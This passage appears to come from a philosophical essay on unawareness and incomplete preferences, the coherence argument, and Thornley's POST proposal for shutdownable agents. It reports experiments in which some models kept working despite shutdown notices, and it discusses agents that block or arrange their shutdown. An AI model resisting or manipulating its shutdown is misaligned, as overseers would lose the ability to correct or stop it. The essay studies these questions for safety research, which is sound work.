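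Forecasts are a less reliable guide to what people want now when an experience would change what they value. If parenthood makes almost everyone love their children, a woman who dreads having a child can predict that she would be glad afterwards. That prediction does not show that she wants a child now, just as the man at the theme park did not want to ride the roller coaster before he tried it.

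There may also be no number to predict, because after a spoonful of Vegemite, Ines might have a preferential gap between it and marmalade, and then no single utility function would describe her preferences. Pettigrew acknowledges that some outcomes seem incomparable but sets those cases aside.

### Possibilities that nobody has in mind

Ines at least knows that she could eat Vegemite. But suppose it has never occurred to her that a riverside garden might flood. She is then unaware of the possibility, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who gives it a probability of zero has considered it and ruled it out, whereas Ines has no degree of confidence in it at all.

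Decision theorists usually begin with a list of possibilities and give each a probability and a utility. A possibility missing from the list has neither. Ines's friend cannot fill in the missing numbers by asking her "How likely is a flood?", because the question would put the idea into her head. Any answer she then had or worked out would not show what she had thought before.

One remedy is to add a catch-all, an item that covers everything not already on the list. Suppose Ines now thinks there is a 20% chance that the garden floods, a 75% chance that it stays dry, and a 5% chance that something happens that she has not thought of. The river flat is worth 20 to her if the garden floods and 80 if it stays dry, and the market flat is worth 66 in either case. On the first two possibilities alone, the river flat scores 0.2 × 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 64, and the market flat scores 0.95 × 66 = 62.7.

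The river flat is ahead by 1.3, but the ranking also depends on what each flat would be worth if something else happened. If the market flat would then be worth 26 more than the river flat, the two would be equal overall, since 0.05 × 26 = 1.3. If the difference were larger, the market flat would be ahead. But Ines cannot say what "something else" would be like, so she has little basis for saying which flat it would favour.

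The catch-all is still useful because it stops her from being certain that her list is complete, and it may give her a reason to sign a short lease. She can also limit its effect. If no flat could be worth less than 0 or more than 100 to her, a catch-all with a 5% probability can change the difference between the flats by at most 5, so it could not have reversed a lead of 10. Pettigrew sets similar limits on the utility of Vegemite. However it tastes, it will be better than severe pain and less valuable than seeing a loved one happy.

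### Revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to mind

When people become aware of a new possibility, they have to fit it into their beliefs. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for doing this, called reverse Bayesianism. An agent who adds a possibility lowers the probabilities of the others without changing the ratios between them. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which an agent who rules out a possibility raises the probabilities of the others, again without changing the ratios.

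For example, suppose Ines has considered only flooding, at 20%, and a dry garden, at 80%. She then realises that the council might build a road through the garden, and gives this a probability of 10%. Flooding and a dry garden must keep their ratio of one to four within the remaining 90%, so flooding falls to 18% and a dry garden to 72%. The rule determines only how the older possibilities share the remaining probability, not how probable the road should be.

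The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change the ratios between the old ones. Suppose Ines sees a water mark on the garden wall. She can think of no cause except the river, so she is 80% confident that the garden floods. Later it occurs to her that a burst water main could have left the mark, and she might reasonably lower her confidence to 50%. But she was already aware of both "it floods" and "it doesn't flood", so reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio of their probabilities to stay at four to one.

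A defender of the rule could say that Ines first added a possibility and then reassessed her evidence, and that the rule applies only to the first step. This is hard to maintain, because she learned nothing new about the wall. She reassessed the mark only because she thought of another explanation for it.

Even when the rule works, it concerns only probabilities. Ines also has to decide how bad it would be to live next to a road, and her ranking of wet and dry gardens doesn't settle this. If she has always hated traffic, she can apply that preference, but if she has no views about traffic, she will have to form some.

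### Acts the agent does not know she can perform

People can also be unaware of their own options. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes an agent who believes she can do A or B when in fact she can do A or C. B and C both have higher expected utility than A. It would be unfair to call her irrational for not doing C, since she is unaware that it is an option. But she cannot do B, so decision theory should not recommend B either.

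Suppose Ines is choosing between the market flat and the river flat, and does not know that the letting agent has a third flat, which she would take at once if she saw it. If a preference is a disposition to choose, she may already prefer the third flat to the other two and be ignorant only of its existence. But if it is an overall evaluation, she can't have a preference about a flat she has never heard of.

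Schwarz considers two conditions on what should count as an option. First, the agent must be able to make it true by some decision available to her. Second, for everything she can bring about, there must be some option that would bring it about if she chose it. Both are plausible, but they can conflict with the idea that decision theory should judge people by their beliefs.

His example of a berry bush shows why an option should not include facts the agent is unsure of. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 70% chance that the berries are blueberries, worth 5 to her, and a 30% chance that they are poisonous tutsan berries, worth −100. Eating a berry has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 100 = −26.5. If the berries are in fact blueberries, she can eat a blueberry, which is worth 5. But a theorist who listed "eating a blueberry" as an option would wrongly recommend that she eat.

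Descriptions of an agent's options can be too vague if they leave out everything the agent is unsure of. Schwarz uses Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. The marksman adjusts his aim when the wind picks up, so the differences are under his control, but he could not describe them. Redescribing his options as decisions or attempts does not help, because he could not describe those precisely either. Schwarz therefore proposes that decision theorists give each available decision its own "virtual" option, which does not describe anything.

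The marksman probably hasn't formed an overall evaluation of each posture. He still chooses among them skilfully and in light of his goals, so he has preferences over them if reliable dispositions to choose are enough for having preferences. On that view, people can have preferences between options that they couldn't name or tell apart in words.

### Whether an altruist can rank her acts

Ines could limit the effect of the catch-all because only so much can go wrong with a flat. People who try to do as much good as possible for everyone, however distant in space or time, have no such limit. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they have no non-arbitrary way to rank any two of their acts by their overall consequences. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he presents the argument as three premises:

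1. To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, an altruist must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to weigh up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no basis for expecting A to come out higher, lower or equal.
3. Her understanding of any act's total consequences is in fact that coarse.

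He represents coarse understanding with a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis such as "AI systems with unintended goals take over" covers futures of very different value, including some where people keep a small share of the universe's resources and others where they keep nothing. One distribution might give these two versions weights of 20% and 80%, while another reverses them. Act A is better than act B only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the distributions disagree, the acts are incomparable.

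One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have unintended goals. He estimates that working on it would change the probability that benevolent people determine the long-term future by between −0.5 and 1 percentage points. The work could lower that probability by making AI companies complacent, for instance. If a future determined by benevolent people is worth 100 and every other future is worth 0, the work changes expected value by between −0.5 and 1. DiGiovanni says that he made up his figures, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The figures illustrate how the argument works, but they are not evidence that the true range includes zero.

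DiGiovanni's case for such wide ranges depends partly on how people discover new possibilities. Suppose an altruist who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that her campaign might help hostile AI systems win sympathy. She should revise her view of the possibilities she has still not thought of, but she would need to know how likely she was to notice good and bad ones. People may be more likely to notice possibilities that make action look worthwhile, or that interest them or their friends. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to correct for these biases. He also does not think an exhaustive list of broad categories would help, because each category would still contain very different futures.

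Full information would close the altruist's gap but not Ruth's. In DiGiovanni's model, the altruist can have a value for every fully described future, and her gap comes from not knowing which future each act would bring about. The small improvement test cannot distinguish the two gaps. An otherwise identical project that was certain to save one more life would be better than the original under every distribution, yet it might still be incomparable with doing nothing.

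The argument also concerns which preferences an altruist can justify, not which ones she has. She may firmly prefer AI control research to doing nothing, but DiGiovanni would say that the research's total consequences do not justify her preference. He allows that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide her.

### Replies in favour of a best guess

Some critics argue that because altruists must choose something, they should always be able to say which act is better. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose gives no reason for either choice, and the earlier discussion of forced choice supports him.

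Others argue that unknown consequences cancel out. An altruist has no idea whether the possibilities she has missed favour A or B, so she should treat them as balanced on average. One essayist compares this to guessing which of two hidden piles of objects is heavier. The piles probably don't weigh exactly the same, but with no information about either, it seems reasonable to expect no difference on average. DiGiovanni answers that altruists do have information, but it points in several directions and they don't know how to weigh it. In his view, such ambiguous evidence does not justify treating the two sides as equal. A defender of precise probabilities will reply that if neither side seems stronger, 50% is the natural estimate. The two camps disagree about whether an agent who cannot weigh her evidence should still assign a precise probability.

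A third reply is that unawareness affects every decision. Someone who eats a sandwich cannot rule out dangers she has never thought of, but nobody concludes that she has no reason to eat lunch. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference between this case and choosing by total consequences is one of degree. People understand sandwiches well and have eaten many safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the missing details leads to the same choice. For total consequences, he thinks, different reasonable ways lead to different choices. This test is sensible, but his critics can dispute which ways of filling in the details are reasonable.

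In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published the results of a competition for critiques of the argument. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, it attracted 76 essays, and first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who also wrote the essay on shutdown discussed earlier. Thornley accepted sets of probability distributions and argued that they justify some preferences after all. Take three acts and two distributions:

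| Act | Expected value under the first distribution | Expected value under the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions, so an altruist who compares the acts in pairs cannot rule out C. But the coin toss beats C under both, so she can justify preferring it to C. If altruists can find real acts like C, DiGiovanni's conclusion that they can never justify a preference is too strong. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called the argument "really neat" but doubted that people could identify such acts in practice. He also thought that being best under one distribution was weak support for an act that might be terrible under another.

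Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours one act over another. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value by the sum of half their widths. If A's range is −1 to 9 and B's is −3 to 3, the midpoints are 4 and 0 and half the widths are 5 and 3, so A's lead is 4/8 = 0.5. This measure avoids a sudden change from a clear preference to none when a single distribution disagrees. Clifton mainly worried that the ends of the ranges are too vague for the formula to guide anyone.

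Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the result is not an independent assessment of his argument.

### Goals whose content the agent does not yet know

A contributor to LessWrong has argued that a superintelligent AI could not have coherent preferences because it would pursue things it had not yet discovered. The essayist uses a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, who call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both new and possible to learn from. The essayist reasons that such a system must adopt goals whose content it does not know in advance to keep making discoveries, and that it cannot consistently rank such goals.

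The essay illustrates this with a scientist who searches for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, to peaceful contact, or only to a Nobel prize. She ranks these outcomes very differently, so the search itself seems to have no single place in her ranking. She pursues it anyway for the thrill of discovery. The essayist concludes that her preferences are incoherent, though she need not follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse by her own preferences than another available to her.

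But an agent can be uncertain about outcomes and still rank every gamble. Suppose the scientist thinks the search has a 1% chance of peaceful contact, worth 1,000 to her, a 0.1% chance of invasion, worth −5,000, and a 98.9% chance of an ordinary career, worth 10. The search is then worth 10 − 5 + 9.89 = 14.89, which gives it a single place in her ranking even though its three possible outcomes rank differently. If a teaching job is worth 12, she prefers the search.

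The essayist anticipates this reply and argues that the scientist has no basis for assigning probabilities, because she may not even know the range of possible discoveries. Taking an average, on this view, would be arbitrary. If so, she may be unable to place the search anywhere in her ranking. That would be a preferential gap, not the contradiction of ranking one thing both first and tenth. This version of the argument is close to DiGiovanni's, and a defender of best guesses would respond to both in the same way.

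An agent can also want to discover something without knowing what it will discover. The scientist might value any discovery by how much it explains, and use Pettigrew's formula to spread her credence over possible scores. If she values the search for its own sake, as the essay suggests, she has a simpler reason to rank it highly. The definition of open-endedness also concerns what is new to an observer, and a system could surprise people for years with results it had predicted itself.

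The essay supports its argument with a mathematical model. One function sorts incoming signals into internal variables, a second works out how those variables are related, and a third ranks the resulting plans. The essayist argues that the system always sorts the signals before it ranks the plans, so by the time it ranks them, the world may have changed and the variables may no longer mean what they did.

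Readers had trouble following the model. One pointed out that it used the same letter for different functions, and asked which quantities were fixed. He noted that if the variables already have values, a function meant to predict the first variable from the others could just return the first variable's value. He also expected the system to rank states of the world, regardless of what data it had received about them. The essayist replied that nobody can do this, because agents can rank only their own representations of the world.

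That may be true, and Edith's attempts to square the circle show how much can depend on a description. But a system could have a complete ranking of all its representations, even if some were out of date. When it discovered something it had no representation for, it would have to add one and decide where to rank it, as Ines did with the road.

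## Whether a rational agent can lack preferences

Ruth has no rate for trading apples for oranges, and so far this has cost her nothing. Many writers on AI safety have argued that such gaps must cost an agent something sooner or later, and that capable agents will therefore not have them. Their reasoning is called the coherence argument:

1. Unless an agent acts like a maximiser of expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own preferences than another course it could have taken.
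2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act like maximisers of expected utility.

An agent with a gap in its preferences has no utility function to maximise, so the conclusion that advanced agents will maximise utility implies that their preferences are complete. People who accept this conclusion often predict that these agents will gather power and resist being switched off.

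Thornley objects that nobody has proved premise 1, although many papers and posts present it as a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means, roughly, that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, if the gambles are otherwise alike. Continuity means that long enough odds can make up for any option, however good or bad. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result concerns which preferences a utility function can represent, not losses.

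Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they are about beliefs. If an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1 because it is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The case for premise 1 therefore depends on money pumps. A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it knew in advance which trades were coming.

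### How Ruth could lose an apple

Ruth arrives at a fruit stall with basket X⁺, which holds 4 apples and 4 oranges. The stallholder tells her that he will offer to swap it for Y (1 apple and 7 oranges), and then to swap Y for X (3 apples and 4 oranges). She has a gap between X⁺ and Y and another between Y and X, so her preferences don't stop her from making either swap. If she makes both, she goes home with what she brought, minus one apple. Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997.

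The stallholder cannot get a second apple out of Ruth in the same way, because Y ranks above a basket of 2 apples and 4 oranges on both of her weightings. An agent with wider gaps could lose more.

Ruth's preferences allow her to lose the apple but do not force her to. Someone who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would be in a worse position, because she would want to make every trade in the circle.

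Thornley replies that Ruth can protect herself by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she swaps X⁺ for Y and the stallholder then offers X, she keeps Y, because she likes X less than the X⁺ she turned down. She loses nothing by refusing X, since she did not prefer it to Y. So she ends up with Y, or with X⁺ if she never swaps, and she prefers none of the three baskets to either.

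The rule never makes Ruth act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Taking C would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Ruth would have turned down A knowing that both remaining options were worse, which an agent who looks ahead would not do.

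The condition about knowledge matters. Suppose Ruth takes Y, but the stallholder unexpectedly takes it back and leaves her to choose between X and an empty basket. The rule forbids both because they are worse than X⁺, so she has to break it. Thornley would blame this loss on her ignorance of what was coming. An agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake, by trading a good basket for a better one that the stallholder then takes away.

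### Whether the past should matter

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most careful defence of the money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which argues for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Gustafsson has to show that a rational agent would not escape the pump in the way Thornley describes. He uses the premise that a rational agent's preference between two options does not depend on past events.

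Suppose Ruth has a twin with identical preferences who was given Y, and the stallholder offers each of them X for it. The twin may accept, but Ruth, who gave up X⁺ to get Y, has to refuse. The two women have the same basket, the same offer and the same preferences, and on Gustafsson's premise it is irrational for them to respond differently.

Whether Ruth has violated this premise depends on what a preference is. If a preference is an overall evaluation, as Hausman holds, she has no preference between X and Y before or after the swap, and she merely uses the rule to pick between two options that her preferences permit. If a preference is a reliable choice, as Thornley defines it, she has acquired a preference for Y over X by giving up X⁺. Thornley's own definition therefore makes his view more vulnerable to Gustafsson's objection than Hausman's would.

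He answers that this does not matter for his purposes, because Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about which artificial agents people will build. An engineer who wants an agent with preference gaps needs to know only that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. If Gustafsson is right, that agent will be irrational in one respect, but it will not lose any apples.

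Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those money pumps do not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences, and the claim that such an agent must act like an expected utility maximiser loses most of its support.

Other philosophers reject the requirement directly. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) holds that rational preferences need not be complete and therefore need not be transitive. An agent may rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without having compared A and C. Bradley requires only that she not strictly prefer C to A, since that would create a cycle like the one in the tea and cocoa example.

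### Contracts that close a gap

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit it. They imagine that the two of them share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. David gives anchovy a utility of 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Taken as a single agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

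So the pair will not swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John and David give up these vetoes. Their example has several random offers from a menu of five toppings, but three toppings and one offer are enough to show how the contract works. Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and the offer is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. The pair always accepts pepperoni in place of mushroom.

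| Other swaps they accept | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Mushroom for anchovy, and anchovy for pepperoni | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Only mushroom for anchovy | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| Only anchovy for pepperoni | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Without the contract, they get anchovy half the time, mushroom a quarter of the time and pepperoni the remaining quarter. With it, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. Both gain 0.25, and from then on they act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

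If the pair were three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David would give way three times as often as John. They could correct for this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David's concession has only a one-in-three chance of taking effect.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent can gain from such a deal whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third. The small improvement test relies on the same pattern. They show that if an agent has gaps but not this pattern, a utility function can represent its preferences by treating the gaps as ties. They conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because an agent with any other preferences has a reason to change them.

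Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an outline rather than a rigorous proof, and they list several of its weaknesses. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the second assumption could still fit an agent whose planning was done in advance, by its designer or through its training.

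### Planning with gaps

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) denies that gaps in an agent's preferences lead to dominated strategies. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell's pair does badly because it looks only one step ahead and keeps whatever it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent can have the same gaps without doing either.

The pizza table supports him. A pair that planned ahead would compare the four policies before the first offer and reject "neither", because accepting both swaps is better for David and for John. They disagree about how to rank any two of the remaining three policies, so the pair could avoid the dominated policy and still have gaps between all the others.

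Petersen adapts a rule of Bradley's for choosing from a set of options. The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, then any option it ranks exactly equal to one it has already discarded. For example, if Ruth has a twin of basket X in a paper bag and has never compared it with X⁺, she should discard the twin along with X. In Petersen's version, the agent applies the rule to whole plans, and if several remain, it avoids any that was worse than another at an earlier stage. This extra condition serves the same purpose as Thornley's rule.

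He proves that an agent who follows this procedure never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds whether the agent pursues whichever plan looks acceptable at each step or predicts its own later choices and works backwards. It also holds when outcomes are uncertain, but for an agent that does not work backwards, the proof requires the further assumption that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

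This refutes the claim that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies. One might still worry that the procedure makes the agent come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Each of the three remaining pizza policies matches a complete ranking of the toppings. Once the pair has chosen a policy, an observer could predict everything the pair does from the matching ranking.

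Petersen compares this to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can see where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred the hay before it set off. He concludes that an agent's later behaviour does not reveal which plans it was willing to follow at the start.

A critic in the comments replied that this only moves the problem to the first moment. If an agent picks one plan arbitrarily and then sticks to it, it might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. The critic argued that safety depends on what the agent does afterwards, not on how many plans it would have accepted. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes other conditions to prevent such behaviour, and that the agent's willingness to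 accept several plans makes those conditions possible. He acknowledged that he had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all of them would behave.

Another critic described a case in which planning ahead makes an agent cross a gap. Suppose that Ruth holds basket X and knows that she can swap it for Y, and then swap Y for X⁺, which she prefers to X. Petersen's procedure forbids keeping X because she would miss X⁺, so she has to swap X for Y even though she has no preference between them. Petersen pointed out that she may then keep Y or swap it for X⁺, so the gap between those two baskets remains. The critic was worried about the first swap. If an AI system is running in X and X⁺ but switched off in Y, it would arrange its own temporary shutdown to get something better later. Some people had hoped that gaps would keep the system from interfering with its shutdown button, but in this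 case they would not.

### What happens when new trades appear

Petersen's strongest results about lasting gaps concern agents that do not know what they will be offered. If new choices lead only to options the agent already had in mind, it never has to favour one side of a gap, but it may have to if new options appear. Suppose Ruth swaps X⁺ for Y and thinks the trading is over, and the stallholder then offers her X. She has to keep Y to avoid ending up with something worse than she gave up, although she could have chosen either if she had met the same offer first. Petersen calls this kind of narrowing "trammelling".

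He proves that it has a limit. The options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many new choices appear, the agent will remain free to choose among at least one option from each class. Ruth's baskets fall into two classes, one with X⁺ and X and one with only Y. She may have to reject X at some point, but no series of trades can make her favour X⁺ over Y or the reverse.

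The theorem depends on being able to sort the options in this way, and for most people that is impossible. If we add a basket with 5 apples and 8 oranges, Ruth prefers it to all the others, so she can compare it with both X and Y, but she still cannot compare X with Y. The new basket would have to belong to both classes. Ines's flats are similar, since a large enough discount on one would lead her to choose it. The limit applies best to an agent whose gaps no improvement could close.

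Philosophers disagree about how rationality requires an agent with gaps in its preferences to choose between gambles. Suppose a letting agent puts the lease for the river flat in one envelope and the lease for the market flat in another, tossing a coin to decide which goes in which. The left-hand envelope also contains a voucher for five pounds off the rent. However the coin landed, Ines does not prefer the flat with the voucher to the other flat, so a principle called Statewise Maximality permits her to take the right-hand envelope. But both envelopes give her an even chance of each flat, and only the left-hand one takes five pounds off the rent, so a principle called Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance. On that view, Ines may lack a preference between the flats, but she makes a mistake if she turns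 down the voucher here.

### Agents designed to have gaps

Thornley argues that agents can have gaps in their preferences without losing out, and he wants engineers to create such gaps. He is trying to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem about why this is difficult. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers what it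 expects to happen afterwards.

So the agent has to lack a preference between continuing to run and shutting down. This lack of preference has to be a preferential gap rather than exact indifference, because a gap can persist when the prospects of a longer run improve slightly. If the agent were exactly indifferent, any such improvement would give it a reason to protect itself.

Thornley calls his proposal Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from when it starts running until it shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and no preference between any two of different lengths. It might prefer making 50 paperclips in five days to making 40 in five days, but have no preference between either of these and making 10 in one day. Since Thornley defines preference as reliable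 choice, the agent would choose at random between trajectories of different lengths.

When people lack a preference between two options, they usually form one if either option improves enough, but no improvement would make a POST agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length with each other, its options therefore fall into separate classes by length, as Petersen's limit requires.

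In 2025 Thornley proved that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent that follows this principle maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

Suppose that a paperclip-making agent can spend one paperclip to block its shutdown button:

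| | Paperclips if it runs for 1 day | Paperclips if it runs for 5 days | Chance that it runs for 5 days | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips if the chance is fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 50 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Block the button | 9 | 49 | 99% | 48.6 | 29 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because it values blocking at 48.6 and leaving the button alone at 30. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ values blocking at only 29, so it leaves the button alone. It would make the same choice with a figure other than 50%, because blocking produces one fewer paperclip at every length the agent considers.

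The example also addresses the worry that an agent satisfying POST, because it chooses randomly between lengths, would sometimes resist shutdown at random. Blocking the button only changes the odds of a longer life, and the agent reliably refuses to give anything up for that. But if the agent gave up nothing by blocking the button, the last column would show a tie, and Neutrality+ alone would not stop the agent from blocking it.

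Thornley's proposal does not require the agent to have good goals. An agent that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would still have no reason to give anything up for a longer life. He therefore describes POST as a third line of defence, in case engineers fail to make agents that do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks POST would also be easier to train than either, because it does not depend on complicated facts about human preferences.

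### Training agents not to care how long they run

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually discourages random choice. In the standard setting, where the agent always knows what state it is in, some policy that never randomises is at least as good as any other. Thornley's method, called DReST, lowers the agent's reward for repeating a trajectory length and prevents it from remembering which lengths it has chosen.

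Suppose an agent plays the same game twice and can choose a short or a long version each time. A perfect game earns 1 point, but the second earns only 0.9 if it is the same length as the first. An agent that always plays the long version earns 1.9. It could earn 2 by alternating if it had a memory, but without one it does best by tossing a fair coin before each game, which gives it different lengths half the time and an average of 1.95.

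Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents can reach a button that delays the end of the game. The researchers scored them on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths an agent chooses:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length).

With two possible lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at each length that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The agents learned to score well on both measures, which Thornley and his coauthors call initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents.

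In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural-network agents and language models. On grids not seen in training, agents trained with DReST scored 11% higher on usefulness than agents trained with ordinary rewards under one learning algorithm, and 18% higher under another. At least by this measure, the results don't support the fear that random choice would make agents less competent at their task.

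The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a kind of problem that the training had not included, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
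| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row is more encouraging than the first. After training, influencing shutdown was almost never either model's most likely answer, but Qwen still gave it an average probability of 30%. An agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never give anything up to change the odds of shutdown, so the models had moved towards that behaviour but had not reached it.

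A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that covers four language models describes a smaller effect. Models trained with DReST gave answers that influenced shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models fine-tuned with a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points on a follow-up test in which influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

These experiments show that training can produce something like the behaviour Thornley wants in small systems and simple settings. They do not test whether a far more capable agent, with long-term plans and the ability to change itself, would keep the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell have that kind of agent in mind, and Petersen's theorems show only that it would not need to close the gaps to avoid a sure loss.

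### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that the measure of usefulness hides a serious loss of performance. Suppose a grid has one coin within reach in a short game and two in a long game. An ordinary agent presses the button that extends the game and collects two coins every time. A neutral agent plays each length half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. If the long game had 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one 50.5 on average, and both would still have perfect scores.

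He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, so he shouldn't pay them. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores how its choices affect how long it runs, even when running longer would let it do much more good.

Thornley intends the agent to ignore this, so Thorstad's objection is that the design makes the agent less useful, not that it fails to work as intended. As he notes, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which the expected number of coins would capture better. An owner might reasonably accept some loss of usefulness for an agent that never resists being shut down. But an agent that won't give up anything to run for longer also won't give up anything for repairs whose only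 benefit is to keep it running, and its owner may want those repairs.

Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the existing evidence is weak. In one experiment with thirteen models, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) kept working through a list of problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a notice that the next step would trigger a shutdown. Instructing them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These models date from 2025, and the task involved no serious harm, so the results are weak evidence of what more capable agents would do when the stakes were high.

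Thornstad also suggests that an agent might not need gaps in its preferences to shut down safely. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to shut down once a person asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing to run could do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason to comply. But Thornley proposed POST for the case where training fails to produce such an agent. The two disagree about how likely that failure is.

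Another way to secure obedience is to drop the continuity axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction "lexical priority" over an agent's other tasks, as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter before the rest. No number of paperclips could then make up for disobeying the instruction. This violates continuity because even a tiny chance of disobedience would matter more to the agent than any other gain. But lexical priority does not require gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent could rank every pair of options first by obedience and then by paperclips, and so have complete preferences without maximising expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

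## Experiments on people and on language models

Ruth has a gap by assumption. With real people, an experimenter has to rule out indifference, carelessness, and a preference they have not yet recognised. Economists have tried asking people outright, charging them to postpone a choice, offering them a coin toss, and asking the same question again.

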